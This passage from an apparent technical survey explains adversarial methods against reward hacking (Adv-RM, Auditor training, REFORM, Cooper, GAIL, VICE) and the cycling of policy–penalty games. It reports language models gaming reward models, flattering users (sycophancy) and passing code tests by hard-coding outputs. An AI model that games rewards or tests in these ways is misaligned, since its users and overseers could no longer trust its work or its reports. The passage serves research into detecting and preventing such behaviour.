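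Coste and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges and made 25% of the labels wrong in some runs, roughly matching how often people disagree. They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates up to 12,500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and neither cautious rule overoptimised. When they trained the language model against the scores instead, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a drift penalty to eliminate it. A drift weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2 and lost performance. Training probably led to more overoptimisation than best-of-n because it can move the model towards responses that all five reward models overrate, while best-of-n only chooses among responses the unchanged model writes.

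### A policy that searches for disagreement

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a policy to seek out disagreement between two reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a target model R₁ and a second model R₂, with both models' scores normalised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting language model's responses to prompt x.

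One could simply maximise the gap between R₁ and R₂ among responses that R₁ scores above T(x). Bukharin and colleagues decided against this because both models might rate a response highly and differ only on how highly. Adv-RM therefore maximises

R₁(x,y) − λR₂(x,y), subject to R₁(x,y) > T(x)

They tried λ = 8, 10 and 12. The table shows the effect on five invented responses when T(x) = 0 and λ = 10.

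| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Gap | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Good, rated highly by both | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| Gibberish, overrated by R₁ only | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Good but unusual, underrated by R₂ | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Gibberish, overrated by both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −13.5 |

The weighted objective ranks gibberish that only R₁ overrates above a good response, whereas the plain gap ranks the good response higher. But the weighted objective can't distinguish that gibberish from a good response that R₂ underrates, and it steers the search away from gibberish that both models overrate.

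Each round of Adv-RM has four steps:

1. An adversarial policy starts as a copy of the language model and trains on this objective by reinforcement learning, with a heavy penalty for responses below the threshold.
2. A filter keeps the responses that R₁ scores above T(x) and whose value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary responses.
3. Each remaining response forms a pair with an ordinary response to the same prompt that R₁ scores above average. The ordinary response gets the label "preferred".
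4. About 1,000 of these pairs join the original human comparisons, and a new reward model trains on everything from scratch.

The next round attacks the new reward model. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits because the responses found are too similar to one another.

### When uncertainty predicts quality

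Before retraining anything, Bukharin and colleagues checked whether uncertainty indicates bad responses. They trained two reward models on preferences from a gold reward model, then compared the uncertainty of each response with its gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, which is almost no relation, and −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy. R₁ gave similar scores to both sets, so a difference in R₁'s scores does not explain the gap.

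They conclude that high uncertainty helps find bad responses, but that penalising uncertainty directly during policy training is not ideal. Most responses early in training are ordinary, and for those the penalty adds noise to the reward. This is compatible with the gains Coste and colleagues measured, because a penalty can add noise for most responses and still stop the policy when it reaches the extreme ones. A threshold like MOReL's, which ignores small disagreements, would fit the two correlations better than a penalty proportional to u.

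The −0.05 is hard to interpret because Bukharin and colleagues redefine uncertainty as R₁ − λR₂ just before this experiment, and they may have plotted either that quantity or the plain gap between R₁ and R₂. With λ near 10, the redefined quantity is mostly R₂ with its sign reversed. If they plotted it, the result would mean that R₂ hardly tracks quality on ordinary responses, which would reflect a weak reward model more than disagreement. If they plotted the plain gap, their conclusion follows more directly.

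*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes ADVPO, a method that estimates reward uncertainty from the last layer of the evaluating model and flags unreliable regions as the policy updates.

### Is a found response really worse?

Adv-RM labels every response it finds as worse than an ordinary one, and no person checks the pairs before training. However, Bukharin and colleagues asked judges about similar responses that Adv-RM found for three large public reward models. Four people judged 50 samples per method, and two language models judged responses to 128 prompts. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the found response higher but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

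| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Many of the responses found this way were plainly bad. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. The 24% from Llama 405B is probably due more to a weak judge than to good responses, since Bukharin and colleagues note that adversarial examples may fool language models too.

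For two of the three reward models, however, annotators did not confirm the label in about a fifth of cases. Some of these may be ties, because annotators could call two responses equally good. If the same rate held in training, about 200 of the 1,000 added pairs would have a wrong or arbitrary label. The rate could be lower, since the retraining experiments used smaller reward models and a different R₂. In the synthetic version of those experiments, the gold model scored 93% of the found responses on the training prompts more than 1.96 standard deviations below ordinary ones.

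When Bukharin and colleagues gave R₁ and R₂ equal weights, the success rate fell from 93% to 16%. Removing the filter lowered it to 73%, and removing the threshold lowered it to zero. These ablations suggest that disagreement alone is a poor sign that a response is bad, and that the label comes largely from R₂'s low score. The label's accuracy therefore depends mostly on R₂'s accuracy.

The method can mislabel good responses that are unlike anything in R₂'s training data, such as a correct proof by an unusual method or a one-line answer where the data contain only long ones. If R₁ correctly gives such a response a high score, the search can find it, and retraining teaches the new reward model to score it below an ordinary response. The language model then learns to avoid it, just as the policy in the worked example never tries C. This should happen more often when the language model can write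 better responses than the ones people compared for the training data. A person could estimate the share of wrong labels to within about eight percentage points by reading 100 randomly chosen pairs, which seems like little work compared with the rest of the method.

### After two rounds

After two rounds of retraining, the adversarial policy no longer succeeded, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped. They then trained language models on the new reward models. With real preference data, these kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. Ordinary training peaked after about 80 steps with real data and about 50 in the synthetic setup. In the synthetic setup, the best quality reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that reward hacking began later. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3%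 to 84.0%.

The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Most of the extra time went into training the two adversarial policies, at 192 GPU-hours each.

A failed search doesn't mean that the reward model has no errors left, because a different search might find them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss responses that all the reward models overrate. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out that Adv-RM's evaluation did not include standard attacks on its retrained models. In their tests on reward models and search-engine rankers, training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Models could also seem more robust than they were when the attacker had a small search budget, so their attacks scored up to 256 altered texts at each of up to 512 steps.

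Tamber and colleagues don't need a second reward model because they choose alterations that shouldn't improve a text, such as misspellings, swapped words or an inserted irrelevant sentence. Training penalises any increase in score over the original. They report that combining several kinds of alteration protects better than any single kind and reduces reward hacking when a language model trains on the resulting reward model. These labels are less likely to be wrong than Adv-RM's, but they cover only errors near existing texts.

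### An outside comparison

The closest thing to an independent test of Adv-RM comes from a competing method. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a "Hacker" policy to get high scores from a frozen reward model, while an "Auditor" network learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also earns more when the Auditor takes its response for a genuine one. Afterwards the Auditor is frozen, and the real language model trains on

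R(x,y)·A(x,y)^γ

where A is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine and γ, usually 2 or 3, sets how severely a suspicious response loses reward.

Adv-RM served as a baseline. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

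| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Code gaming (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1 | 3.8 | 44.8 |
| Single reward model | 67.6 | 56.9 | 79.2 |
| Average of an ensemble | 49.8 | 40.6 | 66.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 36.4 | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 32.3 | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 18.4 | 78.6 |

Adv-RM reduced both problems but was only two to four points better than averaging an ensemble, although it kept more helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues explain that both of its reward models share the biases of their training data. If people tended to prefer flattering answers, both models score flattery highly, so the search does not target it.

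Beigi and colleagues also tested the assumption that everything the search finds is bad. They counted a Hacker response as an exploit only if it scored well above the response that people preferred and its activations did not point in the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses. The final model gamed 18.4% of coding tasks with this filter and 27.9% without it. For sycophancy, the figures were 36.4% and 40.3%. So treating everything the search found as bad led to more gaming and sycophancy, at least for the Auditor.

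These comparisons come from the developers of the winning method, who had more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals. They argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. But their Auditor is also frozen during the final training, so the policy might get around it too in a long enough run.

### Taking the label from the writer

Adv-RM can only find responses that a reward model overrates. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a method called REFORM to look for both overrated and underrated responses. REFORM uses two language models, one that follows human preferences and one trained on the same preferences reversed. It builds each response word by word, choosing among the model's most likely continuations. With the first model, it chooses the continuations that the reward model scores lowest, and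 with the reversed model, those that the reward model scores highest. REFORM labels the first model's responses as good and the reversed model's as bad.

The good responses with low scores correspond to action C, which a policy would never try by itself. The search also needs no adversarial policy, and it used only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best. The search raised the number of pairs in one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790. On average, padding, repetition and misspelling affected the retrained reward models less, though capital letters affected them slightly more. Their accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other.

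The label can still be wrong, because steering a well-behaved model towards low scores may produce a response that deserves its low score. The retrained model would then learn to raise that score. Pathmanathan and Huang had two language models judge whether the responses kept their class, and they suggest collecting human labels where the budget allows.

### Updating the reward model and the policy together

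All of these methods finish correcting the reward model before the final policy trains. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead updates both at every training step. Its reward model scores answers to maths problems and receives the correct final answer as an input. At each step, the policy, a language model, writes 16 answers per problem and trains on their scores. The reward model then trains on a pair of answers, one right and one wrong.

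The right answer is one of the 16 that a rule-based checker accepts. The wrong one is a version of that answer in which another language model has changed the reasoning to reach a false result, and the checker must reject it. On a test set, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers because it often failed to read unusual formats. Of the answers it rejected, 28% were correct. If Cooper had used the policy's rejected answers as negative examples, more than a quarter of them might have had the wrong label.

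| Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy on five maths tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.9 |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9 |
| Checker alone as the reward | 57.5 |
| Cooper | 58.0 |

With the fixed reward model, accuracy on one of the tests collapsed around step 120, when the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5, and the reward model's accuracy on a separate test barely changed. The pattern was the same with a second language model. Cooper scored only half a point higher than the checker alone, so most of the benefit may come from the checker.

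It is also unclear why Cooper prevents the collapse, since the policy's own exploits never enter the reward model's training as wrong answers. Hong and colleagues argue that the reward model adapts as the policy changes and so removes exploits before they accumulate. But when the checker accepts none of the 16 answers to a problem, Cooper has no right answer to build a pair from and skips the reward model's update. A policy that exploited the reward model on every attempt at a problem would therefore go uncorrected on that problem.

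## The link to generative adversarial networks

Cooper, which updates a reward model and a language model in turn, resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older method that trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. The discriminator takes a sample and outputs the probability D that it came from real data. The discriminator learns to classify samples correctly, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the method.

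Adversarial co-training closely resembles GAN training, with the policy in place of the generator and the penalty in place of the discriminator. The match is exact in some cases. In others it fails because co-training does not automatically have labels, whereas a GAN does because each of its samples is known to be real or generated.

### The optimal discriminator

Suppose a sample x has frequency p_data in the real data and p_policy among the generator's samples. The discriminator's objective is the average of log D on real samples plus the average of log(1 − D) on generated ones, so x contributes

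p_data·log D + p_policy·log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D = p_data / (p_data + p_policy)

The 2014 paper proves that the game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and D is one half everywhere. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gives this as the ideal equilibrium, but adds that the analysis fails for finite networks trained on finite samples, where training can cycle or collapse.

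The formula gives 0/0 for an x that neither the data nor the generator ever produces. Training does not constrain the discriminator's output there, so a policy that reaches such a region receives an arbitrary reward until the discriminator trains on the states the policy visits there.

The generator's original loss is log(1 − D). When D is near zero, this loss barely changes with the discriminator's output, so a poor generator gets little guidance. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, use a sum of two common losses instead. With its sign reversed, the sum is a reward for the policy:

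log D − log(1 − D) = log(p_data / p_policy)

A state nine times as common in the data as under the policy has D = 0.9 and a reward of 2.2. A state equally common in both has D = 0.5 and a reward of 0, and one nine times as common under the policy as in the data has D = 0.1 and a reward of −2.2.

A state's reward therefore changes as the policy changes. The next table has two states, X and Y, and X makes up 90% of the data.

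| Policy's share of X | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | −2.2 | −1.76 |
| 50% | 0.59 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.10 | 2.30 | −0.07 |

The policy moves towards X until X's share reaches 90%. If it overshoots, Y has the higher reward and the policy moves back. Once the distributions match, both rewards are zero and the policy gets no signal. Reversing the sign again gives log(p_policy/p_data), which can serve as u in the penalised reward. Like CQL's penalty, it grows with the ratio of the policy's frequency to the data's, but only logarithmically.

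### The policy as the generator

Finn and colleagues studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which the designer has an expert's demonstrations and wants the cost function that explains them. One standard version assumes that the expert produces a run τ with probability exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c is the unknown cost and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Finn and colleagues build this assumption into the discriminator:

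D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)]

Here q(τ) is the probability of the run under the policy, which the designer can compute, so only the cost c and the normalising constant Z have to be learned. They prove that GAN training with this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning. The generator's loss becomes the average learned cost plus the average of log q(τ), up to a constant. Minimising this loss favours low-cost runs and varied behaviour.

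An ordinary discriminator outputs one half everywhere once the policy matches the expert, so it contains no information about which states are better. In the special form, the total reward still goes to zero, but c does not become constant. It converges to the function for which exp(−c(τ))/Z equals the expert's distribution, regardless of the policy, and the designer can keep it after training. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence could make training more stable, but their paper reports no experiments.

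They also explain why anyone would use a GAN when the policy's probabilities are known, so it could be fitted directly to the demonstrations. Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. A policy too simple to represent both choices may fit the demonstrations best by spreading its probability over everything in between, including the obstacle. Adversarial training would push it to pick one side, because the discriminator can easily distinguish a crash from the expert's driving.

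*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes a GAN as a reinforcement learning problem. The actor's action is to set every pixel of an image. The environment then shows either that image or a real one, chosen at random, and returns a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. The actor cannot see the real image, since otherwise it could copy it. The critic predicts the reward from the image shown, so it acts as the discriminator.

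The actor's images don't affect the reward, so the true value is always 0.5 and the true policy gradient is always zero. But the critic learns only from examples, in which the features of real images predict reward. The actor adds these features to its own images but earns no more reward, and the critic then lowers its estimate for such images. Pfau and Vinyals use this to explain why an actor and a critic, whose objectives normally complement each other, become opponents in a GAN.

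An ordinary agent can affect its reward. If its critic trains on real outcomes, the results of highly rated actions can correct the critic's estimates, so it can settle on the right values. A penalty that trains only on where samples came from is like a GAN's discriminator, because it rises or falls as the policy changes, regardless of what the policy achieves.

### A discriminator as the reward

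Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned the analogy into a working method, known as GAIL. The agent has a fixed set of expert runs and no reward. It can act in the environment but, unlike a DAgger agent, it can't ask the expert anything. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy runs in the environment.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step towards separating the policy's state–action pairs from the expert's.
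3. The policy takes a small, limited step towards pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the probability that a pair came from the expert. The reward is 2.30 where the expert's frequency is nine times the policy's, 0.69 where the frequencies are equal, and 0.11 where the expert's is one ninth of the policy's. When the policy matches the expert, every pair earns 0.69, so here too the reward no longer distinguishes between pairs. Because the reward is positive everywhere, it can also favour longer runs, which may matter when a run ends early because the robot falls.

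Ho and Ermon show that the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its visitation distribution and the expert's, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are equal. They did not want an exact match with the recorded state–action pairs, because in a large environment a finite set of runs omits most of the pairs the expert might visit, and an exact match would forbid the policy from visiting those. A discriminator network of limited size generalises between similar pairs, which reduces this problem.

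They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, which fits the policy directly to the expert's choices, and with two older methods on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however many demonstrations it was given. On the simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed but not the amount of interaction with the environment, which was about the same as for training the expert on the true reward.

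When the goal is only to copy the expert, it makes sense to train the policy against a discriminator that distinguishes its state-action pairs from the expert's, because any pair the expert would never produce is wrong by definition.

### A success classifier that the policy fools

In many robot tasks, a person can provide pictures of the finished job but no demonstrations. One can train a classifier on these pictures and on failed states, freeze it, and reward the policy for states the classifier labels as successes. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that the policy can learn to exploit such a classifier, just as it exploits a frozen novelty estimator.

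VICE keeps training the classifier. After each round, it adds the states that the current policy visited to the training data as failures and leaves the success examples unchanged. If the policy finds a state that the classifier mistakes for success, its visits to that state become failure examples, which lower the state's score. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's output.

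Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a frozen classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy. They also trained an agent on the true success signal, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, for the setting where the agent needed to succeed only once per run.

| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
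|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Arm pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot starts three metres from its goal, so with the frozen classifier it apparently ended up further away than it began. VICE beat the true signal on two tasks, probably because a reward of 0 or 1 gives no guidance until the robot first reaches the goal, while the learned reward rises as the robot gets closer. The maze result is weaker because the spread between runs was larger than the gap between VICE and the frozen classifier.

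VICE labels every visited state as a failure, including real successes. Suppose the success examples are spread evenly over ten finishing positions and the policy always ends in one of them. That position makes up 10% of the examples and all of the policy's final states, so D is 0.09 and the reward is −2.3, even though the policy always succeeds. If the policy finished equally often in all ten, D would be 0.5 and the reward 0.

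Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by building the policy's known action probabilities into the discriminator, as Finn and colleagues did. In theory, the learned part of the discriminator converges to the log-probability of success and does not fade as the policy improves. But it still depends on the examples. If a robot puts a book into a free slot that no example shows, p_data is zero for that outcome, and each new visit lowers D further.

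### Asking a person about the best-looking states

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adds human answers to VICE. At fixed intervals, the robot shows a person the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last query, and the person says whether it shows success. If it does, the image is added to the success examples. Otherwise nothing changes, because the image is already among the failures.

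The first approach, querying the images the classifier was most uncertain about, did not work well. Those images are often ordinary failures rather than the high-scoring images that the policy exploits. This is evidence for querying the highest-scoring states.

They tested the method on a real robot arm that saw only camera images. Each task began with 80 success examples, and the robot made one query every 250 or 500 steps, 25 to 75 in total. The table gives the success rate over ten trials.

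| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | Queries without VICE | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Ten trials can't separate 100% from, say, 85%, but the frozen classifier's three zeros are hard to attribute to chance.

A few answers can change the discriminator a lot while the new outcome is still rare among the stored states. Suppose an ordinary discriminator trains equally on the success examples and on 10,000 stored states, and the robot has put the book into the new slot once. If the person answers yes, that outcome is 1 of 81 success examples but only 1 of 10,000 stored states, so D for it rises from 0 to 0.99. The effect shrinks as the robot repeats its success. Once 2,000 of the 10,000 stored states show the new slot,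 a single yes leaves D at 0.06 and 20 yeses are needed to bring it to 0.5, so the person has to keep answering as the policy changes.

The stored states come from the current policy and all earlier ones. Pfau and Vinyals tried a similar store of old samples for GANs and could not reproduce even simple distributions correctly. An inexact match to the examples matters less here, because a robot can shelve the book without using each slot as often as the examples do.

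### Real transitions against predicted ones

A discriminator can also compare a dynamics model with the real environment. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train a classifier on pairs of transitions that begin with the same recorded state and action. One ends in the real next state and the other in the model's prediction. With p for the real probability of a next state and q for the model's, the best classifier C satisfies

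log C − log(1 − C) = log(p/q)

They add this term to the reward:

(1 − γ)·log r(s,a) + log(p/q) − (1 − γ)·log(1 − γ)

If all rewards are positive, the discounted sum of this quantity in the model is at most the logarithm of the real expected return, for any policy and any model. This sum has the same role as MOPO's penalised return, but in practice the bound holds only if the classifier is exactly optimal.

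For example, suppose an action succeeds half the time, but the model predicts success 90% of the time. Each predicted success then adds log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 to the policy's reward, and each predicted failure adds log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. On average, each use of the action lowers the reward by 0.37. If the model predicted success 50% of the time, both terms would be zero.

The model trains against the classifier to make its transitions look real. The policy and the model maximise the same bound, so they are not adversaries. This biases the model towards good outcomes, and the classifier term penalises this bias. In a small grid world where random drift moved the agent, the learned model's drift pointed towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one trained with the correct dynamics.

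In another grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to make the same prediction for every state in a 3×3 block, which blurred the obstacles. The classifier term kept the policy away from places where the model was wrong. Without it, the policy tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal.

The classifier penalty hurt performance on simulated robots when the agent could collect new data, because it discourages visits to the states where the model needs correcting. Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of those experiments and kept only the GAN-style training of the model. That version roughly matched MBPO on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. These benchmarks therefore don't test the classifier as a penalty, and the evidence for that use comes from the grid worlds and the proof.

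This method's label is closer to what an uncertainty penalty needs than the labels the other methods use. The designer already knows whether each transition is real or predicted, and if the classifier can tell a prediction from a real transition, the prediction is wrong. But the classifier needs real transitions for comparison. If nobody has tried action B, the classifier has never trained on B, and its output there is as unreliable as the model's.

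### A fixed estimator instead of a game

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, avoid the game because GAN training can be unstable. Their method, RED, applies random network distillation to imitation. The predictor trains to copy a random target network on the expert's state–action pairs and is then frozen. The policy's reward is

exp(−σ·error)

where σ is a constant that keeps the reward close to 1 on most of the expert's pairs. The reward never changes, so training the policy becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Wang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of the adversarial methods.

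The frozen estimator has the same blind spot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its error is zero on the expert's pairs but can also be zero elsewhere. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the second is always 0 in the expert's data, and the target function is 2x₁ + 0.1x₂. The simplest predictor that fits the data is 2x₁. At the input (0, 1), the squared error is only 0.01, so with σ = 1 the reward is 0.99. A discriminator would lower its score there after the policy's first visits, but RED's predictor never trains on the policy's data.

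To fix this, they average the error over several random targets, which are unlikely to all ignore the second coordinate. They concede that this lacks the guarantee of the kernel method they based the idea on. Averaging makes blind spots rarer, but a policy searching for high reward can still find the remaining ones.

*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that RED performs worse when expert data are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that RED may perform poorly when the starting policy is far from the expert, or when the inputs are the large compressed states of a learned world model. It therefore estimates the distribution of the agent's behaviour as well as the expert's, which encourages exploration early in training. This brings back the comparison between data and policy that a discriminator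 makes, but uses distillation networks to make it.

### Where the analogy fails

A GAN always has labels for its training samples, because a sample's label is its origin. An image made by the generator is labeled "generated", however good it looks. A penalty has to reflect whether a state is bad, or at least whether the model is wrong about it, and the state's origin determines neither. As a shortcut, COMs and Adv-RM both treat what their search finds as bad. The 2026 survey notes a related problem in GANs, that the discriminator's loss may track the perceived quality of images poorly.

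Using log(p_policy/p_data) as u in the penalised reward shows the cost. Take the earlier dataset in which 80% of the records show action A, worth 1.0, and 20% show action C, worth 2.0. Maximising the expected reward minus λu gives

| λ | Probability of choosing C | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 1.65 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.40 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.23 |

As λ grows, the policy's probability of choosing C approaches 20%, its frequency in the data. C is safe and well recorded at every λ, and the penalty discourages it only because the policy chooses it more often than the data collector did.

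An action missing from the records has a p_data of zero, so its ideal penalty is infinite for every positive λ, and the policy would refuse it even if it were worth 100. A real discriminator is a network with finite outputs, so a new action may start with a moderate penalty because it resembles a recorded one. But each time the policy tries the action, the discriminator gets another example labelled as the policy's, while the data still contain none. The penalty grows with experience, and success does not reduce it unless somebody adds the outcome to the data, as the person did in the tests by Singh and colleagues. Refitting an RND estimator on the same visits would lower u instead.

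## Cycles, forgetting and collapse over repeated rounds

When the policy changes, the discriminator's penalty changes too, and the policy then changes again in response. These changes don't necessarily shrink, so the policy and discriminator can cycle around a solution without reaching it. A refit can also undo a correction from an earlier one. The policy can collapse, repeating one exploit so consistently that correcting the score no longer changes its behaviour.

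### The smallest example

Suppose a policy's behaviour is a single number θ, and all the recorded data lie at 0. The penalty at position x is ψx, with the slope ψ as its only parameter, so the policy's penalty is θψ. Policy training adjusts θ to reduce θψ, while penalty training adjusts ψ to increase it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the policy matches the data and the penalty is flat.

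With a step size h, the updates are

θ ← θ − hψ

ψ ← ψ + hθ

If θ and ψ are updated simultaneously with step size h, every step multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + h². At h = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps. A smaller h slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If the updates alternate, so that ψ responds to the new θ, θ² + ψ² − hθψ stays constant. Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with h = 0.1, the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03.

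Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, study this game as a minimal GAN, with θ as the generator and ψ as the discriminator. They prove that simultaneous steps move outward at every learning rate and that infinitely small steps trace a circle. While the policy is to the right of the data, the penalty keeps getting steeper. The slope is steepest when the policy reaches 0, and nothing in the objective flattens it there, so it pushes the policy out on the other side.

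Subtracting a damping term (c/2)ψ² from the penalty's objective reduces the cycling by changing the penalty's update to ψ ← ψ + h(θ − cψ). The table shows the distance from equilibrium after 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0.

| Updates | Damping c | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 0 | 1.02 |
| Simultaneous | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Simultaneous | 2 | 0.0004 |
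| Simultaneous | 10 | 0.37 |

When the damping c is below 2, the policy and the slope spiral inward. The rotation disappears at c = 2, which matches the critical value that Mescheder and colleagues derive. With much more damping, the slope stays so small that the policy moves towards 0 very slowly.

In full-sized GANs, the discriminator can be damped by penalising the size of its gradient at the real data points. Training with this penalty provably converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium at which the generator reproduces the data exactly. In experiments on large image datasets, training without the penalty quickly led to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image, while training with it was stable.

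The instability arises when the data fill only a thin slice of the input space. This is plausibly true of a robot's data too, since most combinations of joint angles and speeds never occur.

In the alternating game, the average of θ over a full cycle is close to 0, although θ itself never settles. Guarantees like ATAC's, which apply to a random mixture of all the policies from training, can therefore hold while the latest policy is still cycling.

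### Different learning speeds

Another common remedy is to let one player learn faster than the other, as in the leader–follower schemes that Rajeswaran and colleagues compared. This alone doesn't stabilize the undamped game. If the policy's step size is a and the penalty's is b, the growth per step is √(1 + ab), so step sizes of 0.01 and 1 give the same growth rate as 0.1 and 0.1. Mescheder and colleagues also found that unequal learning rates didn't help this game converge.

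The convergence proof in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) requires that, for any fixed generator, the discriminator settles on a best response that varies smoothly with the generator. The θψ game doesn't meet this condition, because the penalty has no best response unless θ is exactly 0. If θ stays at 0.1, for example, ψ rises forever. With damping, the best response is ψ = θ/c. A policy that moves slowly enough then always faces roughly that slope, which pushes θ steadily towards 0.

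Their proof also requires both step sizes to shrink over time, with the generator's becoming negligible compared with the discriminator's. For example, the generator's step after n updates could be 1/n and the discriminator's 1/n^0.6, which makes the discriminator's about 40 times larger after 10,000 updates. The result holds only if training starts near a suitable solution, and it excludes networks built from the common ReLU units. With equal speeds, one can prove only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution.

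Heusel and colleagues explain that a generator that changes too fast keeps driving the discriminator into new regions before using what the discriminator learned in the old ones. But they warn that learning rates don't translate directly into speeds, because a step by one player may disturb the other far more than an equal step in return. Designers therefore have to find a good ratio of learning rates by experiment.

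*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that a large enough fixed ratio between the players' learning rates can make an equilibrium stable, provided the faster player's objective curves there, so that it has a locally unique best response. The θψ game fails this condition because θψ is linear in ψ. ATAC relies on a fixed ratio of this kind, updating its critic 1,000 times faster than its policy.

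### Cycles without an opponent

A policy and a critic can cycle even when the critic is trained only for accuracy. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-step example in which the policy chooses a number θ and the true reward is −θ²/5, so the best choice is 0. The critic predicts wθ and is trained to reduce its squared error at the policy's current choice. When the policy and critic each follow their own gradient, the parameters circle θ = w = 0 many times before reaching it.

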